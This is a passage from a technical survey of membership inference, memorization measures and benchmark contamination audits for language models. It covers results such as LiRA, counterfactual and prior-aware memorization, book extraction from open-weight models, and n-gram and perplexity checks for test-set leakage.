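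BookMIA is the clearest case of a test set in which fame can be mistaken for membership. Its members come from books that GPT-3 had demonstrably memorized, and its non-members from books first published in 2023 or later. The members are therefore also older and more famous, and a model's low loss on them could come from their age, fame or membership. DC-PDD improved most over Min-K% on this test set, raising the AUC from 0.639 to 0.725. But the blind baseline reached 0.914 without using the model's outputs, so that improvement is little evidence of better membership detection. A classifier tested only on authors it hadn't trained on still reached 0.803.

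Careful matching has not been enough to remove such differences. *SoK* (2024) describes a word-counting classifier that could tell members from non-members in every available test set that researchers had assembled after the fact, including one whose makers had matched the publication years of their books, between 1850 and 1910. When a test set has a high blind AUC, nobody can tell from that set how much of a membership test's result is due to membership. The test might still detect membership while also responding to style.

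Newer test sets vary in how well a blind classifier can separate members from non-members. WikiMIA-24 repeats WikiMIA's design with later non-members, and Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova (2025), in *FiMMIA*, reached a blind AUC of 0.999 on it, against 0.998 for the best membership test. Hallinan and colleagues tried a better design, pairing the 2016 version of a Wikipedia summary (the member) with a version of the same summary from 2024 or later (the non-member). This keeps the topic constant, and the blind AUC fell to 0.577, below the 0.640 of the best reported membership test. But the near-copy problem remains, because the new version may keep many of the old one's sentences, so a low loss on it can come from exposure to the old version.

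### Tests with matched members and non-members

One way to get comparable groups is to use the order of training. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, used Pythia models saved shortly before the end of their first pass over the deduplicated Pile. The members were texts the model had already trained on, and the non-members were texts it had not yet reached. Because the developers had shuffled the data, the two groups differ only by chance.

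Taking members and non-members from the corpus's own training and held-out parts is less safe if the developers deduplicated only one part. Suppose a rare document has two copies. Deduplication removes one if both fall into the training part, but both survive if they fall into the held-out part, because the developers compare held-out texts only with the training part. Repeated documents are then more common among non-members than among members. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that a word-counting classifier reached an AUC of up to 0.86 on some splits made this way.

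On the new split, blind classifiers scored between 0.490 and 0.505. Six membership tests did no better, with AUCs from 0.487 to 0.513 and standard errors of about 0.013 on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. None was significantly above chance. The study could have missed a very small effect. It also sampled from the whole Pile, so the tests might still work on a particular source such as GitHub.

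*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a broader benchmark, finds somewhat better results. Its non-members come from held-out data or from the unused remainder of the sources behind OLMo 2. The researchers kept only texts with less than 20% of their 13-grams in the training data, and the average overlap was 5.3%. They then searched the training data for members with nearly the same word frequencies, and matched dates and text quality where they could. Blind classifiers scored within 0.02 of chance on every kind of data.

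Across 18 methods tested on models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, the best AUC was 0.68, reached by both the old zlib score and a method trained on labelled members and non-members. On pretraining data alone, zlib averaged only 0.59. Average scores for the more effective methods differed sharply by kind of data.

| Data | AUC | Exact copies of each member |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.62 | 9.0 |
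| Academic papers | 0.50 | 1.1 |
| Java code | 0.64 | 1.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.57 | 1.0 |
| GSM8K, a set of school maths problems | 0.88 | 6.0 |
| GSM8K with written-out reasoning | 0.90 | 1.25 |
| MATH with written-out reasoning | 0.74 | 1.5 |

The number of exact copies doesn't explain why the purpose-built maths problems were much easier to detect than web pages, which had the most copies. Developers often generate many variants of such problems, and exact counts miss reworded versions. Shi and colleagues did not test whether these variants made the problems easier to detect.

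The researchers also made a mismatched version of the benchmark by choosing the members at random. AUCs shifted by up to 0.42, and not in a consistent direction. On mathematical web pages, the mismatch raised the AUC of perplexity by 0.29 and lowered that of zlib by 0.31. Subtracting a fixed amount therefore can't correct an old result.

Even the matched version may inflate the scores. Shi and colleagues filtered the non-members for overlap but did not require the members to share equally little text with the rest of the corpus. The members may therefore contain more phrases that also occur in other documents, a difference that a classifier counting single words would not detect. In Duan and colleagues' experiments, filtering the non-members for overlap alone raised the AUC considerably.

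### Sources without usable non-members

OLMo-Detect omits some sources that are heavily represented in the training data. Shi and colleagues left out Wikipedia and Wikibooks because they could find no matched non-members, since a developer who trains on a whole encyclopedia leaves no comparable text to test with. They also left out arXiv papers and a collection of mathematical proofs and code, because every candidate non-member shared too much wording with the training data. The best AUC of 0.68 therefore does not cover these sources.

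Relaxing the requirements brings back the earlier problems. If the limit on overlap is looser, most of the text in the non-members also appears in the training data. A test that uses articles written after the training data ended may detect their date instead of membership.

A statistical correction for unsuitable non-members is another possibility. Yang, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *Shift-Aware Score Transport for Privacy Auditing Without Retraining*, consider an auditor who has known members, but whose only non-members come from a different distribution. Their method has three main steps:

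1. Turn each text into a list of numbers with a separate, pretrained model.
2. Learn from the available non-members how the membership score depends on these numbers.
3. Use that relationship to estimate what scores non-members would have if they resembled the members, and compare the members' actual scores with the estimate.

The method measures how much a model reveals about its training data overall, and doesn't decide whether any single text is a member. It assumes that non-member texts with the same numbers have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they come from, and that the available non-members cover the range of texts found among the members. Yang and colleagues expect both assumptions to fail at times, so they measure how much the error grows as the estimate moves further from the available data, and lower the final result accordingly.

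Both assumptions are less reliable for famous text. The number of copies of a speech on the web affects the loss, but numbers that describe its subject and style may not indicate whether there are three copies or three thousand. If all comparable texts are in the training data, the auditor has no non-members from which to estimate the score such a text would have if it were unseen.

### Training many reference models

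The most direct solution is to compare a text with itself, under models that did and did not train on it. The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, does this with many reference models, each trained on a random half of a collection. About half of these models have therefore trained on any given text. The auditor fits one distribution to the text's losses under the models that trained on it and another to its losses under the rest. If ℓ is the text's loss under the model being tested, the score is

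log p(ℓ | trained on x) − log p(ℓ | not trained on x).

Suppose that losses on a text average 2.00 for models trained on it and 2.02 for models that weren't, roughly the difference that Banaei and colleagues measured for one exposure, and that both distributions are normal with a standard deviation of 0.05. A tested loss of 1.98 then gives a score of 0.24, which means that this loss is 1.27 times as likely if the model trained on the text as if it didn't. If the text had even odds of being in the training data, this result raises the probability of membership from 50% to 56%.

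LiRA handles well-known text better than the simpler scores do. A well-known passage has a low loss under all the reference models, because even those not trained on the disputed document were trained on other copies, so a low loss alone isn't evidence of membership. But near-copies also appear in some of the random halves of the data used to train these models and not in others. This adds variation to the losses of models trained with and without the document, making the two distributions harder to tell apart.

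Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models on parts of C4 to test how well LiRA could perform. They used 128 reference models for most tests, since doubling that number improved the AUC by only 0.2%. They trained each model for one pass over an amount of text suited to its size.

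| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1.018 billion | 0.553 |

The AUC scores were better than guessing but stayed below 0.7, and they did not rise steadily with model size. They did rise with repetition. For a 140-million-parameter model, the AUC went from 0.573 after one pass over its training data to 0.797 after ten. Few outsiders could run such a test on a commercial model, because they would need a similar training collection and the means to train models on it more than a hundred times. Hayes and colleagues see their figures as an upper bound on what less demanding tests could achieve in this setting.

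Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA scored as most likely to be in a 140-million-parameter model's training data, 287 were not in it. Among the 713 that were, even the easiest to extract would have needed more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of a verbatim copy, so extraction could not have confirmed that they were members. For many other members, the chance of a correct classification was close to 50%, and the classification could change with the order of the training data.

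## Separating memory of one document from knowledge of common text

When a model recites a page word for word, the source may be one document, thousands of copies elsewhere, or a pattern that many documents share. A low loss is ambiguous in the same way, though recitation seems to be better evidence of the model's training because the model is unlikely to produce the page by luck. Several measures try to separate the three possible sources, mostly by estimating how well the model would have done had it not trained on the document in question.

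### Why extraction overcounts

*Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of extraction test. A tester without access to the training data has to find a prompt that makes the model produce some of it. A tester with access can prompt the model with the start of a known training passage (the prefix) and check whether it produces the rest (the suffix). The prefix and suffix are usually 50 tokens each.

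The simplest extraction test checks only the model's most likely continuation. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) instead compute the probability that the model produces the whole suffix, the text that follows the prompt in the original document. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 90%, the suffix has a probability of about 0.5%. They count a suffix as extracted if its probability is at least 0.1%, which for 50 tokens requires a geometric mean of about 87% per token.

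Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, use Bayes' rule to explain why a high probability is ambiguous. For a prefix p and a suffix s,

P(s | p) = P(s) × P(p | s) / P(p).

The probability of a suffix s after a prefix p can be high because P(s) is high, meaning that the suffix is common in general, or because P(p | s) / P(p) is high, meaning that the prefix is closely tied to this suffix. For example, a model might complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe". Even if that exact sentence was in the training data, the model may have supplied the name because it is a common placeholder. An extraction test would count the sentence as memorized either way.

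### Training models with and without a document

Counterfactual memorization is how much better a model predicts a text when that text was in its training data than when it was not. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it for a document x as

mem(x) = E[acc(A(S), x) | x in S] − E[acc(A(S), x) | x not in S],

where S is a random part of the data, A(S) is the model trained on it, and acc is the share of the document's tokens for which the model's top guess is correct. If models trained on a document get 70% of its tokens right and other models get 45%, its score is 0.25.

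The team estimated this for three collections: news articles, web pages from C4, and English Wikipedia. They took about two million documents from each collection and trained 400 models with 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of those documents. They reused the same 400 models for every document, as LiRA does with its reference models. About 100 of the models had trained on any given document, and about 300 had not. The team needed many models because random differences between training runs can hide the effect of one document when only a single pair of models is compared.

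Unusual documents scored highest. An announcement in capital letters scored 0.65, a report about a suspended Texas student 0.28, and a templated article about stock options 0.036. Documents scored low either because they were easy even for models that had not trained on them or because, like badly formatted pages, they were hard even for models that had. The models were small and made 60 passes over their data, so the scores are much higher than one would expect after a single pass.

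About 38,000 of the news articles had at least one near-copy in the collection, and their scores fell as the number of near-copies rose (correlation −0.39). Much of this is due to the experiment's design. If an article has ten near-copies, a model trained on a random quarter of the collection has a 94% chance of seeing at least one of them, even if it never sees the article itself. Wikipedia articles that all begin by describing an unincorporated community in some county of Virginia also scored low, because the model learns the template from the other articles.

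### What to remove

When a text is common in the training data, the result depends on what the researchers remove. In the earlier example, 2,000 pages reproduce a speech in full and another 5,000 quote it. Here we also assume that 40 of the full copies come from one archive, and that a model trained on everything predicts 98% of the speech's tokens correctly. The accuracies after retraining are invented, but they follow the pattern that the experiments on repetition suggest.

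| Text removed before retraining | Accuracy after retraining | Counterfactual memorization |
|---|---|---|
| One page | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| All 40 pages from the archive | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| All 2,000 pages with the full speech | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| These pages and the 5,000 that quote it | 0.45 | 0.53 |

The model can recite the speech, yet removing any single page from the training data makes no measurable difference because the other pages remain. The effects of removing each page separately would add up to about zero, although removing all of them together lowers accuracy by 38 points. An obscure letter with a single copy could score 0.08 if training on it raised accuracy from 0.47 to 0.55. By the one-page measure, the letter would then count as better memorized than the speech, even though the model cannot recite the letter.

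The right value in the table depends on the question. The archive's owner, who wants to know what its copies contributed, should look at the second row. Someone asking whether the model learned the speech from its training data should look at the last row, where the remaining accuracy of 0.45 comes from general knowledge of the language and subject. A report of counterfactual memorization is therefore incomplete unless it states what the researchers removed.

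### Removing texts and retraining

In practice, removing every copy is difficult. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. Given the first 25 tokens of each document, the model produced the next 25 exactly in 151,598 cases. They then deleted every exact occurrence of these 50-token sequences, which made up about 0.05% of the data. A new model trained from scratch on the remaining data still completed about 40% of the deleted sequences.

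One of these sequences begins with a page's heading, "Instructional Supports and Resources", and continues with a standard definition of dyslexia. Exact filtering deletes the definition only where it follows that heading. The definition presumably remained on other pages that quote it, and the new model could learn it from them. Other surviving sequences came from plant guides, pages on family names, and citations of study guides, all of which follow templates. The team searched the original data for a random sample of the surviving sequences and found near-copies of every one.

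A stricter filter deleted any 50-token stretch that shared five or more consecutive tokens with the sequences. The new model, trained on the filtered data, completed only about 1% of the sequences, mostly patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. But the filter also deleted about 31% of the training data. A filter strict enough to catch scattered quotations also removes much unrelated text that happens to use the same phrases, so the comparison no longer isolates the effect of the sequences.

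The team also showed that a model can memorize a text from near-copies, without any long exact match. They fine-tuned models on up to 2,000 versions of a recent text, each with tokens replaced at random. Even with about half the tokens replaced, the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, learned to complete the original word for word. Different versions kept different tokens, so together they contained the whole text.

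Liu and colleagues conclude that n-gram overlap is an inadequate definition of membership. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) objects to the further claim that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorization. It argues that near-copies are in effect members, so a model that completes a line of the US Constitution after exact copies are removed from its training data has still memorized the line. The objection is sound for the words themselves, but it doesn't help identify the page they came from. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the experiment with OLMo 2 1B and also finds many completions of licences and other boilerplate, whose source pages would be especially hard to trace.

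### Contextual memorization

Even after the removal of all copies, there is a choice about which model to compare with. A model that trains for many passes without a text first gets better at predicting it, as it learns the language, and then often gets worse, as it overfits to other texts. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, propose comparing with the best point. Their contextual memorization score is

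(L_min − L_with) / L_min,

where L_with is the current loss of the model trained on the text and L_min is the lowest loss that a model trained without it reaches at any time. The score is zero if L_with is not below L_min. In their version of counterfactual memorization, the comparison is with the other model's loss after the same number of passes.

Suppose that the loss without the text falls to a minimum of 2.0 and later rises to 2.6, by which time the loss with the text is 1.5. The counterfactual score is (2.6 − 1.5)/2.6 = 0.42, but the contextual score is only (2.0 − 1.5)/2.0 = 0.25. Earlier in training, the losses might have been 2.3 without the text and 2.1 with it. The counterfactual score was then 0.09, but the contextual score was zero because the model could reach a loss of 2.0 by learning from other texts alone.

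Ghosh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, an open model, on strings from an artificial grammar and tracked three that occurred with different frequencies. Under a fixed loss threshold, the most frequent string counted as memorized after 6 passes, the next after 10 and the rarest after 12. Under the contextual and counterfactual measures, memorization began in the opposite order. The team had removed every copy of each string from the comparison data, so leftover copies cannot explain the reversal. The frequent strings used common grammar rules, which the model could learn from other strings. The exact order varied with the grammar.

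Famous texts such as the Gettysburg Address are common because people copy them, not because their wording follows from the rules of English. If every copy and quotation of the speech were removed from the training data, a model's best loss on it would probably still be well above the loss of a model that can recite it, so the speech would have a high contextual score. Computing that score takes a lot of compute because it requires retraining for each text. Ghosh and colleagues avoid the retraining by using unseen strings of the same frequency as substitutes. That works for an artificial grammar, but nobody can find an unseen speech that is as widely copied as a famous one.

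### Prior-aware memorization

Tiwari and colleagues try to avoid retraining altogether. Their method, prior-aware memorization, estimates how common a suffix is by testing it after unrelated prefixes. It has four steps:

1. Compute the probability of the suffix after its own prefix, and discard the pair if this is below a minimum. They use 0.01 for suffixes of 4 tokens and 0.0001 for suffixes of 50.
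2. Draw 5,000 random prefixes from the training data, compute the suffix's probability after each, and take the average as the background probability.
3. Divide the probability from the first step by the background probability.
4. Count the pair as memorized if the ratio exceeds a threshold, which they set for each model by averaging the ratios of stock phrases such as "I look forward to hearing from you soon".

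Suppose a suffix has a probability of 0.6 after its own prefix. If its probability after random prefixes is 0.2, its own prefix makes it only three times as likely, so the model probably produces it because it is common. If its probability after random prefixes is one in a million, its own prefix makes it 600,000 times as likely, and the suffix is closely tied to that prefix.

The background estimate is correct on average but can be unreliable for rare suffixes. Suppose a suffix has a probability of 0.01 after one prefix in 10,000 and practically zero after all others, so its true background probability is one in a million. A sample of 5,000 prefixes has a 61% chance of containing none of the relevant ones, in which case the estimate is far too low.

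To validate the ratio, the researchers compared it with counterfactual memorization for 50 prefix–suffix pairs from Wikipedia. The suffixes were names, ranging from "United States of America", which occurred about 500 times, to "Starlicide", which occurred once. For each pair, they retrained a small GPT-2 model on data that omitted that exact combination of prefix and suffix but kept the name wherever it followed other words. The two measures correlated at 0.71 (95% confidence interval roughly 0.54 to 0.83). The ratio therefore ranks such pairs reasonably well, but the test covers only short names in a small model.

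In the largest Llama and OPT models tested, 55% to 90% of the sequences that an extraction test would count as memorized were statistically common by this measure. The share was highest for four-token names. It was still about 40% in a set of sequences that each occurred only once in the Pile, which is plausible because a unique passage can end in ordinary words.

However, some of the published scores are hard to reconcile with the definition. The name of Leon Jaworski, a Watergate prosecutor, gets a ratio of 3.0 after text ending in "special prosecutor". If this pair passed the first step, which requires a probability of at least 0.01, the model would have to produce the name after at least one in 300 random prefixes. A 50-token suffix from a novel gets a ratio of 1.48, which would make it about two-thirds as likely after a random prefix as after its own. Perhaps the researchers rescaled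 the scores without describing how. The percentages are therefore evidence that extraction overcounts, but weaker evidence of how much.

### Famous wording under each measure

Prior-aware memorization corrects for suffixes that are common on their own, but in a canonical text the prefix and suffix are common together. Suppose a model gives "our fathers brought forth" a probability of 0.98 after "Four score and seven years ago" and one in ten billion after a random prefix. The ratio is 9.8 billion, so the phrase counts as memorized. This correctly indicates that the model learned the wording, but the ratio would be just as high if the model had never trained on the copy in dispute. Tiwari and colleagues observe that the passages with high ratios include boilerplate, such as companies' terms and conditions, that appears word for word in several places on the web.

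Counting sequences cause a different error because a model can continue them without having memorized them. The numbers "184, 185, 186" are likely after "181, 182, 183" but very unlikely after a random prefix, so the ratio is high. The table shows the expected verdict for each measure when a model recites the text.

| Text | Counterfactual, one copy removed | Counterfactual, all copies removed | Prior-aware |
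|---|---|---|---|
| Unique document seen over many passes | high | high | memorized |
| Famous speech with thousands of copies | near zero | high | memorized |
| Ordinary sentence ending in a common name | near zero | near zero | common |
| Counting sequence | near zero | near zero | memorized |

Prior-aware memorization classifies the unique document and the famous speech the same way. Removing one copy from the training data distinguishes them, but gives the same result for the speech and the counting sequence, which the model never needed to memorize. Distinguishing all three requires both counterfactual tests, each of which involves retraining the model.

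### Famous and obscure books

Books show how much extraction can differ between texts that were all in the training data. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on 200 books from Books3, a collection of pirated books. They took a 50-token prefix every ten characters through each book and computed the probability that the model would generate the next 50 tokens, the suffix. The table gives the share of each book covered by suffixes whose probability reached a given minimum. All three models in the table were trained on Books3, which contains *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta.

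| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

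The researchers used Llama 3.1 70B to generate nearly all of *Harry Potter* from the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D", but across random passages from Books3 they extracted only about 0.6%. The test also found almost nothing from *Sandman Slim*, although the book was in the training data. A failed extraction is therefore almost no evidence that a book was absent from that data.

Cooper and colleagues had expected popular books to be memorized more, because other sources also contain their text. Those extra copies are a likely reason for the contrast, but the researchers didn't count them, and the books also differ in style. Models don't always reproduce famous books, as the results for Pythia show. For *The Alchemist*, coverage was about 49% in Llama 3.1 70B but 4% to 6% in two models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba.

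A model may also have learned an extracted passage from a source other than the book. The researchers tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model that had not trained on whole copyrighted books, on *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates. Four short stretches counted as extracted, all of them widely copied quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a line from Barack Obama's 2004 speech to the Democratic convention. Similarly, the seven largest models all recited the same two passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both widely quoted online. Extracting long stretches that nobody quotes would be much stronger evidence that a model trained on the book itself.

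The test of Phi 4 was a negative control, a test on text that the model should not be able to recite. In another negative control, the researchers tested Llama models on books published in 2025, after training had ended. In the book they describe in detail, only the copyright notice and popular quotations counted as extracted. Every other suffix had a probability at least 12 orders of magnitude below the threshold for extraction, so chance is not a serious explanation for extracting ordinary prose from a book.

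*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) recommends such controls whenever researchers measure extraction. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) criticizes a study of fine-tuned models for lacking an adequate control. The study's controls could show that the task format alone hadn't produced the overlap with the books, but they couldn't show how much of the overlap was false positives. Even a good control can't show how well a model would recite a canonical text if it hadn't been trained on the disputed copy, because there is no comparable unseen text, a problem membership tests share.

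### Signals inside the model

All these measures use a model's predictions, but memorized text and general skills may also use different parts of the model's weights. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) looks for this difference in the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the loss rises when the weights change in a given direction.

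For a single memorized text, the loss curves sharply along some directions in weight space, because small changes to the weights along them ruin the recitation. Different texts depend on different directions, so averaging over many texts mostly removes this sharp curvature, but directions that many texts use remain curved. Low average curvature therefore suggests that only a few texts depend on a direction.

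The method splits a weight matrix into components and estimates the curvature of each. The researchers record the activations a that enter the matrix and the gradients g at its output, which measure how changes there affect the loss. They average the products aaᵀ and ggᵀ over about 20 million tokens. Each pair of eigenvectors, one from each averaged matrix, defines a component, and the product of their eigenvalues estimates its curvature. The researchers then keep the components with the highest curvature, up to 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero.

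They applied this to three layers of OLMo 2 7B. The original model completed 99.9% of a set of memorized web passages exactly, and the edited model completed 3.4%. Perplexity on other text rose from 19.0 to 22.8. Logical reasoning stayed at 95–106% of its original level, but answering factual questions from memory fell to 74–86% and mathematics to 66–74%. In one example, the edited model set up a word problem exactly as before but then added 20, 80 and 160 incorrectly, getting 220 instead of 260.

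The edited model still completed 16.1% of famous quotations, compared with 3.4% of web passages, but this doesn't show that fame protects a text from the edit. The quotation test required only 8 correct tokens, while the web passage test required 48. If every token had the same independent chance of being correct, a 3.4% success rate over 48 tokens would correspond to 57% over 8. Real errors are not independent, but the difference in length could easily explain why the model completed more of the quotations.

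The results for facts are more informative about common knowledge. Accuracy on the most frequent kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed, while accuracy on the rarest, such as the head of a company, fell by 78%. The frequency ranking came from an earlier OLMo model and is only approximate. Still, this suggests that a model may store very common facts in components it also uses for many other things. If so, curvature separates widely used knowledge from rarely used knowledge, and it could group text that is common in the training data with general skills.

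Removing low-curvature components also impairs arithmetic, so they can't all safely be assumed to store text. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that some of these components may carry out precise calculations, and that memorized text may return after further training. They also need a sample of known memorized passages to choose which layers to edit.

More recent work looks at activations, the values a model computes while processing a text. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts that a single direction in these activations can separate questions that require reasoning from questions that require factual recall. But reciting a famous speech or a private letter is recall in both cases, so that direction would not reveal which of the two the model had learned from a single source.

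## False alarms and missed cases in benchmark contamination audits

A contamination audit is usually meant to determine whether a benchmark score still measures ability. Finding the benchmark's words in the training data isn't enough to determine this. Many test questions come with a passage from Wikipedia or another widely copied source that nearly every model has trained on, so an audit can raise a false alarm by matching only the passage. It can also miss a real leak if the training data contains reworded versions of the questions.

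### Passages, questions, answers and files

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) is a reading-comprehension benchmark. Its makers took passages from Wikipedia and had crowdworkers write questions about them. Each answer is a short stretch of the passage, which the model receives along with the question. Suppose that a passage describes a bridge and the question asks when it opened. At least four things could have leaked:

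| Leaked text | What the model could gain |
|---|---|
| The passage | very little, since the test supplies it anyway |
| The question without the answer | familiarity with the wording |
| The question with the answer | the answer, without reading the passage |
| The whole file in its published order | all the answers, and a memory of which item follows which |

A leaked answer doesn't always raise a model's benchmark score. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) cites earlier work showing that a model can memorize test items without using them when it answers.

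A leaked passage matters much more when the benchmark tests how well a model predicts that passage. GPT-3's developers had planned to report results on four language-modelling benchmarks made of Wikipedia text, but dropped them after finding almost all of that text in the training data.

### The flagged benchmarks in the GPT-3 paper

GPT-3's developers tried to remove test material before training, but a bug left some of it in, and retraining would have cost too much. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that they instead divided each benchmark into flagged and clean items and compared the model's scores on the two. For most of the longer items, one 13-word sequence shared with any training document was enough for a flag.

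This rule flagged over 90% of the items in three reading-comprehension benchmarks. The F1 score gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one.

| Benchmark | Flagged items | Clean items | F1 on flagged items | F1 on clean items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuAC | 7,315 | 38 | 44.3 | 54.1 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 11,136 | 737 | 69.9 | 68.4 |
| DROP | 8,898 | 638 | 37.0 | 29.5 |

The developers then read a selection of the matches. In every case, the training data contained the source passage but not the questions and answers. For DROP, they confirmed this for all the matching documents. The flagged text did appear in the training data, but this overlap had almost no bearing on the scores.

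The scores alone would have been misleading. On QuAC, GPT-3 did almost 10 points better on the clean items, though with only 38 of them this could easily be chance. On DROP it did 7.5 points worse on the clean items, which looks like the effect of a leak, but its developers attribute the gap to the few clean items being different in kind from the rest. This is plausible, because a passage that shares no 13-word run with a huge web corpus is unusual. Selecting non-members for low overlap distorts membership tests in the same way.

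On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, GPT-3 scored 89.9% on the flagged items and 79.3% on the clean ones. Some of the web pages that crowdworkers had used to write the items were in the training data. But a model 25 times smaller, with far less capacity to memorize, showed a similar drop on the clean items. The developers therefore suspected that items copied from web pages were simply easier. They couldn't prove it, so they marked the PIQA result with an asterisk.

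Short items caused another kind of false alarm. In a task where the model unscrambles words, the items that matched the training data were mostly trivial cases such as "kayak", which reads the same backwards. Removing them made the test harder, so the score on the remaining items was lower even though no leak had occurred.

### Overlap search with longer strings

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, use a stricter rule. They built a compressed index of 46 terabytes of web text and other training data, in which they can count any string within seconds. From each test item they take 50-character substrings, moving forward one word at a time, and compute

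η = (number of substrings that occur in the corpus) / (number of substrings).

An item is clean if η is below 20%, suspicious from 20% up to 80%, and dirty at 80% or above. The audit checks the question for most benchmarks, but the passage for reading comprehension.

Common text can still trigger this rule. Suppose someone writes a new question today that quotes 300 characters of a famous speech and adds 60 new characters. At six characters per word, including the space, the item has 52 substrings, and 42 of them lie entirely within the quotation. That makes η 81%, so the item counts as dirty even though nobody has published it before.

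Rewording can hide contamination. If someone copies a leaked question but replaces every eighth word, each 50-character substring contains a changed word, and η can fall to zero. The search is also case-sensitive, so changes in capitalization can prevent a match. Braun cites a study in which paraphrased test items escaped n-gram searches and still inflated scores.

The share of SQuAD flagged as contaminated depends heavily on the matching rule. Using Infini-gram mini, Xu and colleagues found that only 2.8% of SQuAD's passages were dirty when compared with the Pile, although the Pile includes English Wikipedia three times. GPT-3's developers had flagged 94% of SQuAD 2.0, also against a corpus that included Wikipedia. Editors have probably reworded many of the articles since SQuAD's makers copied them in 2016. A single unchanged 13-word run is enough to meet the GPT-3 rule, whereas the Infini-gram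 mini rule requires most of the passage to be unchanged.

Measured contamination also depends on the corpus. Xu and colleagues report dirty rates for SQuAD passages of 40.1% in DCLM-baseline, a large filtered web corpus, and of 2.7% and 33.0% in two crawls from early 2025. They warn that training on such data could lead people to overestimate models' abilities. But the rates cover only passages, so they don't show that any SQuAD question leaked.

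For other benchmarks the warning is better founded. In DCLM-baseline, 27.7% of the sampled questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, were dirty, as were about 32% of those from ARC, a set of school science questions. The team had a language model compare all the dirty items with the documents that matched them:

| What the matching documents contained | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | Crawl of January 2025 |
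|---|---|---|---|
| The question and answer as in the benchmark | 72.5% | 82.6% | 58% |
| The question, with the answer in other words | 4.5% | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| The question without the correct answer | 18.1% | 10.9% | 30.2% |
| An unrelated text that shares the wording | 3.1% | 1% | 3% |

One unrelated match was for the question "Where do you buy vegetables?", which also occurred on a page of disconnected sentences.

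The first row probably includes some reading-comprehension passages. The reported rates imply about 1,730 dirty items in DCLM-baseline, of which about 490 are passages from SQuAD and CoQA, a similar benchmark. The first row covers 82.6% of the total, or about 1,430 items. Only about 1,230 dirty items come from other benchmarks, so roughly 190 or more of the items in the first row must be passages. An answer in SQuAD is part of its passage, so any copy of the source Wikipedia article contains the answer, even if the question never leaked.

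### Perplexity audits and the Ruby result

Auditors who can't search the training data often look for low perplexity on the test items. *LatestEval* (2023) applied this method to reading-comprehension benchmarks, including SQuAD 2.0, and concluded that small models had not memorized SQuAD's test examples but that contamination increased with model size. However, larger models predict nearly all text better and remember more of Wikipedia, so perplexity should fall with size even if the training data contained only SQuAD's Wikipedia passages.

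A recent audit of a coding benchmark has a similar problem. *XREPOTEST* (Le Quang, Cao Van and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models write unit tests, short programs that check other code. The benchmark has 3,642 functions from public projects in five programming languages. To check for leakage, the team computed the perplexity of the projects' existing test functions under two code models.

| Model | Go | Rust | PHP | Julia | Ruby |
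|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-Coder-9B | 3.76 | 5.78 | 4.53 | 4.51 | 26.94 |
| Codestral-22B | 3.52 | 6.11 | 4.81 | 4.40 | 32.74 |

The perplexities don't establish either conclusion that Le Quang and colleagues draw from them, that the models had much less exposure to Ruby test code and that the values for all five languages indicate a low risk of leakage. The projects all had at least 500 stars on GitHub, so the Ruby ones may well have been in the training data too. Ruby tests may be harder to predict because, for instance, they often contain descriptions in plain English, while Go tests tend to follow a few standard patterns. The models may also have trained on less Ruby overall, since model developers choose how much of each language to include and often repeat code in the training data.

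Codestral's perplexity gap between Ruby and Go is weak evidence of whether it trained on this benchmark. The gap is ln(32.74/3.52) = 2.23 nats per token, about a hundred times the 0.022 nats that Banaei and colleagues measured for one exposure in a different model. If Codestral had trained once on every Ruby test, and the effect were similar, its perplexity without that exposure would have been about 33.5 instead of 32.74. Nobody could recognize such a small change without knowing Codestral's perplexity on unseen Ruby tests.

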